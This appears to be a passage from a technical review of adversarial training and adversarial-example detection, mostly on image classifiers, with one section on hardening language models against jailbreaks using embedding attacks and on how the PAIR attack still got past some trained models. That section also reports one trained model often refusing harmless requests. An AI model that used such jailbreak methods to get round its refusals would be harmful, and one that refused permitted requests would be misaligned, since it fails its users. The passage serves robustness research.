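| random start, step of 8/255 | 44.01% | 85.32% | 12.3 |
| random start, step of 10/255 | 46.06% | 83.81% | 12.2 |
| random start, step of 16/255 | 0.00% | 86.05% | 12.1 |
| "free" | 46.18% | 78.38% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.69% | 82.46% | 68.8 |

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training with a random step on MNIST, but their network was only 18.0% accurate under PGD. Wong and colleagues blame the narrow range of perturbations. If an attacker moves each pixel by half the limit ε in a random direction, then by the other half along the sign of the gradient, the total change is always 0 or ±ε. A start drawn uniformly from the whole range also produces values in between. A step of 16/255 narrows the range again, because it is long enough to push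 every pixel to the limit from any starting point.

On MNIST, Wong and colleagues ruled out gradient masking with an exact verification method, which proves for each image whether any perturbation within the limit causes an error. At ε = 0.1, it certified 96.8% of images for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network.

"Fast is better than free" concludes that one-step training is as effective as PGD training. Its CIFAR-10 results don't quite support this, since PGD training was 4.6 percentage points more accurate under attack when both used the same fast training techniques. (Judging by the times, PGD training also ran for about ten more epochs.) Most of the time saved came from changing the network, varying the learning rate in a cycle and using lower-precision arithmetic. These changes cut the time PGD training took to reach 45% accuracy under attack from 83 hours to 17.5 minutes,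 a factor of 284. Replacing PGD with the one-step attack cut it to 6.3 minutes, a further factor of 2.8. Each epoch was about four times faster, but one-step training needed 15 epochs where PGD needed 10.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In one-step training, accuracy under PGD rises for many epochs and then collapses. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) shows it dropping to zero within a single epoch on CIFAR-10. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under FGSM rising sharply at the same time.

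*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weaker attack, and finds that it also happens with a one-step version of DeepFool. It differs from the usual kind of overfitting, where a model memorises the training data, because PGD accuracy collapses on the training images too.

The collapse appears to unfold as follows:

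1. Early in training, the loss is close to linear within the limit. The FGSM input is nearly the worst one, so training on it lowers the true maximum too.
2. On a few images, the loss starts to curve enough for the sign step to lower it, as in the ripple example. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, calls these "abnormal adversarial examples" and finds them before the collapse.
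3. For those images, the defender is no longer training on harmful perturbations. An update that makes the loss curve more sharply can lower the training loss, so nothing in the objective corrects it. The input gradients grow rapidly.
4. The distortion spreads to most images. FGSM now produces inputs that are easy to classify, while PGD finds errors nearly everywhere.

The training loss improves during the collapse, so a defender has to run a multi-step attack from time to time to notice it. Wong and colleagues ran this check on a small batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy fell. Stopping early saved the run with no random start, which reached 38.86% accuracy, and the run with the long step, which reached 40.38%.

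Larger steps make the collapse more likely because they go further beyond the region where the gradient at the starting point is reliable. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) split the CIFAR-10 training images into groups by gradient size and trained on each group separately. As the step size increased, training collapsed first on the groups with the largest gradients.

### Linearity penalties and noise

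If the gradient is constant throughout the limit, one FGSM step finds the exact maximum, as *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) points out. One group of remedies therefore adds a penalty to the training loss that keeps the network close to linear around each image. In 2019, Qin and colleagues penalised the error of the linear approximation,

$$\left| L(x + r, y) - L(x, y) - r \cdot \nabla_x L(x, y) \right|$$

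at the r within the limit where it is largest. Finding that r takes an iterative search of its own, so the method saves computation only if the search is shorter than the PGD attack it replaces. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, instead penalises the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at a nearby point. It needs no search. But the defender has to differentiate input gradients with respect to the weights, which takes additional backward passes and can use up much of what the one-step attack saved. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) belongs to the same group.

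Adding noise requires almost no extra computation. N-FGSM uses stronger noise than Wong's random start and, according to *SORA*, drops the clipping step. It still needs only one gradient, but its training perturbations can exceed ε.

Other remedies adjust the step size for each image or start from perturbations saved from earlier in training. The 2025 thesis directly penalises changes in the abnormal examples and reports negligible overhead.

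Researchers haven't settled on a cause of catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern the network learned to associate with a particular answer. Kurakin's account of label leaking ten years earlier was similar. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to gradual drift in the weights. These explanations may be compatible, since they describe different parts of the network's behaviour.

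Researchers also keep proposing new remedies, including one in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) that uses no noise. It is hard to tell which works best, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing them. One-step training is usable for ℓ∞ at moderate perturbation budgets, but a defender still has to test the trained model against a stronger attack.

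### ℓ1 and ℓ0 budgets

One-step training is harder to stabilise when the budget limits ℓ1 or ℓ0. A network trained on one-step ℓ1 attacks learns to resist their sparse perturbations but remains vulnerable to ℓ1 perturbations that spread over more pixels. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues identified this as the cause of catastrophic overfitting under ℓ1. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) describes their remedy as computing the ℓ1 perturbation from Euclidean geometry instead of picking the steepest coordinates.

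For the ℓ0 norm, Zhong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with either one step or 20 steps of a sparse version of PGD, then tested them with a strong combination of attacks that could change 20 pixels. Accuracy was 36.2% after 20-step training and 0.0% after one-step training.

They traced the failure to the choice of pixels. Under ℓ∞, a collapsed network often fails on a weaker version of the perturbation it was trained on, because the training step was the wrong size. To test whether this also holds for ℓ0, they gradually scaled down the one-step perturbation. The network was 77.5% accurate on unmodified images and 90.4% accurate at full strength, a gap that resembles label leaking. Its accuracy stayed at or above 69.1% at every strength tested in between. Yet the stronger attack, which chose other pixels, fooled it every time. Random starts and adjusted step sizes, which help under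 ℓ∞, therefore do little under ℓ0.

The shape of the ℓ0 budget adds to the trouble. After a small weight update, the attack may switch to an entirely different set of pixels, and the gradient used to update the weights then jumps too. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations. For the CIFAR-10 training budgets they list, the largest possible ℓ2 distance between two allowed perturbations works out as follows:

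| Budget | Largest ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| ℓ0: 360 colour values | 26.8 |
| ℓ1: 24 | 6.9 |
| ℓ∞: 8/255 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2: 0.5 | 1.0 |

Using more attack steps doesn't by itself prevent collapse. Training with a 20-step ℓ0 attack still collapsed unless the attack stopped on each image as soon as it caused an error.

Zhong and colleagues instead smooth the training loss by replacing the all-or-nothing label with a "soft" one, which gives the other classes some probability, and by mixing in the loss on unmodified images. Adding soft labels to plain one-step training raised accuracy from 0.0% to 29.3%, while mixing the losses alone raised it to 2.6%. Using both, along with noise, reached 63.0% in 50 minutes of training, compared with 65.5% in 5 hours and 22 minutes for the best 20-step network. One-step ℓ0 training can therefore work, but it needs more added techniques than one-step ℓ∞ training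 does.

### Language models

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and jailbreaks are prompts that get around those refusals. Adversarial training against jailbreaks has an extra difficulty because text consists of tokens (words or parts of words), which an attacker can't move slightly along a gradient. The attacker has to swap one token for another and test the result, which makes the attack a search over a huge number of combinations.

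R2D2, an adversarial training method from 2024, uses such a search. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each R2D2 adversarial prompt. They avoid the search by attacking the embeddings, the vectors of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so the attacker can perturb them by gradient steps, much as PGD perturbs pixels. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any actual text, but that doesn't matter during training. Ten steps of this attack take 10 forward and 10 backward passes.

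The defender then trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under the perturbation. One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Another, CAPO, instead penalises departures from the original model.

| | R2D2 | CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial prompt | 2,570 | 20 |
| Prompts processed in training | 512,000 | 23,040 |
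| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per batch | 1,567.8 (256 prompts) | 3.2 (64 prompts) |

Xhonneux and colleagues describe their method as 299 times cheaper, which is the ratio of the total passes. That figure needs unpacking. R2D2 doesn't recompute its attacks at every training step, so its total comes to about 324 passes per prompt processed, compared with 24 for CAPO. The embedding attack therefore accounts for a factor of about 13, and the other factor of 22 comes from processing fewer prompts. (The total they print for CAT, 234,000, is too low for 780 batches of 64 prompts at 20 passes each, which would be about a million.)

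Resistance to perturbed embeddings carried over to real text, but unevenly. Five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters were tested against three attacks that produce text, using 40 harmful requests. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 40% of requests against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% against one trained with CAT. None of the three attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO. PAIR doesn't use the target's gradients, so gradient masking can't explain these results. However, PAIR often succeeded against two of the models trained with CAT.

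They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under a token search. This is thin evidence, since their p-value of 0.0075 is what that correlation would give with only four data points.

Every method made models more robust but somewhat less useful. The model trained with R2D2 often refused harmless requests if they were phrased as commands, like the harmful ones in its training data. Models trained with CAT or CAPO refused such requests much less often.

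Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a one-step version of CAPO, with the step size equal to the perturbation limit. It was about as robust as the ten-step version and slightly less useful. By the earlier count, going from ten steps to one cuts the k + 1 multiplier from 11 to 2.

Later work has kept the embedding attack and added to it. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why training on embedding attacks also protects against token attacks. For a simplified model, it proves a bound on the error under token attacks that falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. It also proposes an extra penalty term and tests it on six language models. MixAT, a 2025 method, mixes some token attacks back into training, and its running time is comparable to that of CAT and CAPO, according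 to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

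## How the two families fare against defences and detectors

Ji and colleagues tested linear and nonlinear attacks on defended networks as well as ordinary ones. They used a convolutional network for MNIST, a maxout network for CIFAR-10 and, for SVHN, a "network in network", which replaces each convolutional filter with a small neural network. The attacks were targeted. FGSM and Huang's attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25, while JSMA and Carlini's variant of it could change up to 112 pixels. The defences were:

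- data augmentation, which trains a network on genuine inputs and on adversarial inputs from one of the four attacks, with equal weight;
- robust optimisation, which trains it on the worst perturbation that a linear approximation can find within an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 limit;
- defensive distillation, which trains it on another network's output probabilities.

These are the attacks' success rates, in per cent:

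| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Trained on FGSM inputs | ℓ∞ robust optimisation | ℓ1 robust optimisation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 15.3 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| | Huang | 22.4 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 1.2 |
| | JSMA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| | Carlini's variant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 96.5 | 100 | 79.7 | 98.1 | 39.8 |
| | Huang | 91.9 | 100 | 71.2 | 98.1 | 38.6 |
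| | JSMA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.3 | 21.7 |
| | Carlini's variant | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 64.2 | 100 |
| SVHN | FGSM | 99.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 100 | 7.5 |
| | Huang | 94.6 | 35.4 | 0.0 | 96.7 | 7.5 |
| | JSMA | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 3.0 |
| | Carlini's variant | 100 | 98.0 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 100 |

On MNIST and SVHN, ℓ∞ robust optimisation stopped both linear attacks completely but had little effect on the nonlinear ones. Ji and colleagues attribute this partly to the training perturbations, which are "essentially still linear", and say much the same about data augmentation.

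The MNIST figures for linear attacks are less precise than they look. All 14 non-zero rates that Ji and colleagues give, including those for networks trained on other attacks, are multiples of 1/85, so they probably used only 85 images. If so, FGSM's 15.3% represents 13 images, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 24%.

Data augmentation was also erratic. Training on inputs from Huang's attack raised that attack's success rate on MNIST from 22.4% to 87.1% but cut it on SVHN from 94.6% to 5.4%. After training on inputs from either nonlinear attack, both nonlinear attacks had success rates of at least 99.5% on every dataset, so a lack of nonlinear perturbations in training can't fully explain their success.

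### Defensive distillation

Distillation was the only defence that stopped JSMA. The defender trains two networks of the same size, dividing the logits by a temperature T during training. The first assigns probabilities to each training image, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one, and the second learns from these "soft labels" instead of the ordinary ones. Papernot and colleagues found that JSMA's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

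Carlini and Wagner traced distillation's success to vanishing softmax gradients, which Carlini's variant restores by dividing the logits by T. The variant succeeded on every image in all three 2018 tests. JSMA and the variant both work in rounds and have the same pixel limit, so neither the number of rounds nor the norm explains why JSMA failed and the variant succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation with their optimisation attacks under three distortion measures. All the attacks reached every randomly chosen target, with these average distortions:

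| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations had to be about 80% larger with distillation. These are still small, at about 6 levels out of 255 under ℓ∞.

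Dividing the logits by the temperature T should restore FGSM's gradient too, but Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remains effective against FGSM, and they couldn't explain why.

### Why FGSM reached so few MNIST targets

FGSM's 15.3% on the undefended MNIST network is not directly comparable with the 89.4% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on a maxout network, also with a limit of 0.25. The Goodfellow attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted. Ji and colleagues needed a particular label, which they probably chose at random, as they did when testing their detector.

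Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of target matters, on an MNIST network with a very similar design. They searched for the smallest ε that worked for each image and set no upper limit on it:

| Target class | FGSM: success | FGSM: average ε | Repeated sign steps: success | Repeated sign steps: average ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easiest | 100% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.14 |
| random | 42% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.19 |
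| hardest | 0% | – | 100% | 0.26 |

Targeting alone could therefore account for much of the difference, and the pixel scale probably adds to it. If Ji and colleagues applied the limit of 0.25 on their scale from −1 to 1, it equals 0.125 on Goodfellow and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1. That is less than half of what FGSM needed on average for a random target.

For CIFAR-10, the same limit amounts to 32/255, four times the usual 8/255, which helps explain the 96.5% success rate. But Carlini and Wagner reached a random CIFAR-10 target with FGSM on only 51% of images at any ε. Either the maxout network was much easier to fool, or Ji and colleagues didn't choose their targets at random in this experiment.

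### Separating rounds from norms

The 2018 comparison changes two things at once. Here are its results for the MNIST network trained with ℓ∞ robust optimisation:

| Limit | One step | Many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| largest change (ℓ∞) | 0% | not tested |
| changed pixels (ℓ0) | not tested | 100% |

A fair test would include the untested combinations. Without them, the nonlinear attacks may have succeeded because they are iterative or because they make large changes to a few pixels.

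The limits were not equally tight either. On Carlini and Wagner's similar network, the softmax version of JSMA changed 45 pixels on average to reach a random target. With a limit of 112, a defence could double the number of pixels needed and the attack's success rate might hardly fall. Even Carlini and Wagner's best ℓ∞ attack, however, needed an average change of 0.16 on the undefended network. If the real ℓ∞ limit was 0.125, an attacker using many rounds would also have missed many targets.

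The training also did not match the attacks. Ji and colleagues trained the ℓ∞ network on changes of up to 0.2, close to the linear attacks' 0.25, but JSMA can change a pixel from −1 to 1, ten times the largest change in training. They trained the ℓ1 network on perturbations of at most two pixels and tested it against attacks that could change 112 pixels.

One result for the ℓ1 network contradicts their explanation. On CIFAR-10, the network cut the success rate of Carlini's variant to 64.2% but left both linear attacks at 98.1%. Its training perturbations were linear, yet they helped most against a nonlinear attack that also changes few pixels.

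Other experiments change only the number of rounds. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step training, for example, protected an ImageNet network against one-step attacks but not against iterative attacks with the same ℓ∞ limit. So Ji's explanation holds for one-step training, and the zeros in the table may partly reflect gradient masking. But Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks kept much of their accuracy even against iterative ℓ∞ attacks.

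### Robustness across norms

The distortion norm affects how well a defence works, separately from the number of rounds. Tramèr and Boneh note that thresholding, which turns each pixel fully black or white before classification, works well as an ℓ∞ defence on MNIST. It removes any change too small to cross the threshold, but gives no protection against an attacker who flips a few pixels completely.

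They also prove that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness can be incompatible. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with high probability, say 95%, and many weak features each contain a trace of it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02y and a standard deviation of 1. There are two obvious classifiers:

- One uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each feature by only 0.04 can't affect it, but an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the feature.
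- The other adds up the weak features. Their sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so it is right about 98% of the time. The ℓ1 attacker can shift the sum by only 2, but the ℓ∞ attacker can shift it by 400 and reverse the answer.

Combining the features doesn't help. If the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every weak feature of a +1 input by 0.04, the result is statistically identical to a −1 input whose strong feature the ℓ1 attacker has flipped. No classifier can tell the two apart, so raising its accuracy on one lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount. Averaged over the two attacks, its error rate is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

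Real images needn't behave like this model, but Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training against several kinds of perturbation usually gave an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher than training against each one alone. In the worst case, an MNIST network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that use no gradients. Its apparent ℓ1 and ℓ2 robustness came from gradient masking, even though the training attacks were iterative.

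An attacker can also mix norms by splitting the budget between them. This gains nothing against a linear classifier, because the mixture's effect is a weighted average of the separate perturbations' effects. However, mixing ℓ∞ noise with a small rotation can be stronger than either alone.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* introduced multi steepest descent, a better way to train against several norms. In each round of the attack, the defender tries one step under each norm, projects each result back within that norm's limit, and keeps the one with the highest loss. This raised union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under all the attacks) from 40.6% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.1% to 58.4% on MNIST.

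*S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy can't exceed accuracy under the weakest norm. It adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights and claims the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of limits. Union accuracy remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each input to a suitable mixture of specialised subnetworks, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for multi steepest descent.

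The conflict also arises between norm-limited attacks and semantic attacks, which alter properties such as colour. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured how further training on one attack affects robustness to others. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones.

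### Detecting inputs near a boundary

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and try to detect adversarial inputs. EagleEye, Ji and colleagues' detector, relies on the attacker wanting the smallest perturbation that works. Such an attacker stops as soon as the label changes, so the adversarial input ends up just across a class boundary. Genuine inputs are usually further from any boundary.

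EagleEye estimates this distance with random changes, so it doesn't need to know which attack to expect:

1. It finds the eight 4 × 4 patches of the image that most affect the output.
2. It sets randomly chosen pixels in these patches to fully on or fully off, and finds the smallest share of changed pixels that alters the label. This share, called the probe, stands in for the distance to the boundary.
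3. It changes pixels at that rate to make at least four "shadow" inputs with other labels, and measures their probes too.
4. It compares the input's probe ρ with each shadow's probe ρ′, using the score $1/(1 + e^{1 - \rho/\rho'})$, and averages the scores.

An adversarial input and the shadows all lie just across a boundary, so their probes are similar and the input's score is near 0.5. EagleEye treats an input as genuine if its average score is above 0.625, which corresponds to a probe about 1.5 times as large as the shadows'.

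The table gives precision (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial) and then recall (the share of adversarial inputs that EagleEye flags), both in per cent:

| Dataset | FGSM | Huang | JSMA | Carlini's variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.0 / 99.2 | 96.5 / 100 | 98.4 / 99.2 | 98.0 / 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 / 98.4 | 90.8 / 94.4 | 89.9 / 96.4 | 91.2 / 99.6 |
| SVHN | 88.3 / 99.2 | 88.6 / 96.4 | 87.3 / 99.2 | 88.2 / 98.8 |

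Neither family is clearly harder to detect. Precision is lower for linear attacks on MNIST, but that may only be because these attacks seldom succeed, which leaves fewer adversarial inputs to detect while the number of false alarms stays the same.

EagleEye's precision would be far lower in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues describe their test sets as roughly balanced between genuine and adversarial inputs. On that basis, it wrongly flagged about 12% of genuine CIFAR-10 images in the FGSM test. If only 1% of incoming images were adversarial, about 93% of its alarms would be false.

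EagleEye can also estimate an adversarial input's original label. Most of the input's shadows should fall back into its original class, so EagleEye picks the most common label among them. This recovered the right label for 85.6% of the inputs it detected from Huang's attack on MNIST and 66.0% of those from JSMA on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who knows about the detector can keep perturbing an input after its label changes, to move it farther from the boundary. Ji and colleagues tried this with much looser limits, allowing nonlinear attacks to change up to 448 pixels and linear attacks to change each pixel by up to 1. Linear attacks moved 5% to 38% of inputs as far from the boundary as the genuine originals, and nonlinear attacks moved 21% to 73% that far. Ji and colleagues claim a success rate below 40% throughout, but their own results contradict this. In most successful cases, the perturbation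 had to be more than 2.5 times as large as before.

The tests of EagleEye did not include PGD, which keeps raising the loss until its rounds run out and so can end well past a decision boundary. FGSM with a fixed ε can also overshoot. EagleEye depends on the attacker minimising distortion, regardless of the number of rounds.

### Detecting unusual inputs

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) looked for differences between adversarial inputs and ordinary data, first by comparing whole batches of images using a statistical distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. The distance between genuine MNIST training and test images was 0.105. It rose to 0.14 for JSMA inputs and 0.603 for FGSM inputs at ε = 0.275. FGSM is easier to detect because it alters the whole image, while JSMA changed only about 20 pixels on average. A test based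 on this distance needed 50 FGSM inputs, or 100 JSMA inputs, to detect the attack in all 200 trials.

To catch single inputs, they retrained the network with an extra "outlier" class for adversarial images. These are the shares of adversarial MNIST images that the network put in that class:

| Trained on | Tested on | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | FGSM, ε = 0.28 | 99.9% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 83.8% |
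| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 96.6% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | JSMA | 9.6% |

Training on JSMA inputs also helped against FGSM, but training on FGSM inputs hardly helped against JSMA. This fits Ji's view that defences built on linear perturbations miss nonlinear ones, although the two attacks also differ in their number of rounds and their distortion norm. The extra class wrongly flagged only 0.5% of genuine MNIST images as adversarial.

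It worked less well on Android malware, where features are either present or absent. The network didn't become better at recognising JSMA inputs, but the attacker had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3.

Combining this kind of detector with EagleEye would make evasion harder, because the larger perturbations that move an input away from a boundary also make it look less like ordinary data. But attacks adapted to a particular detector have since defeated many such detectors. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks can evade theirs, with more computation.
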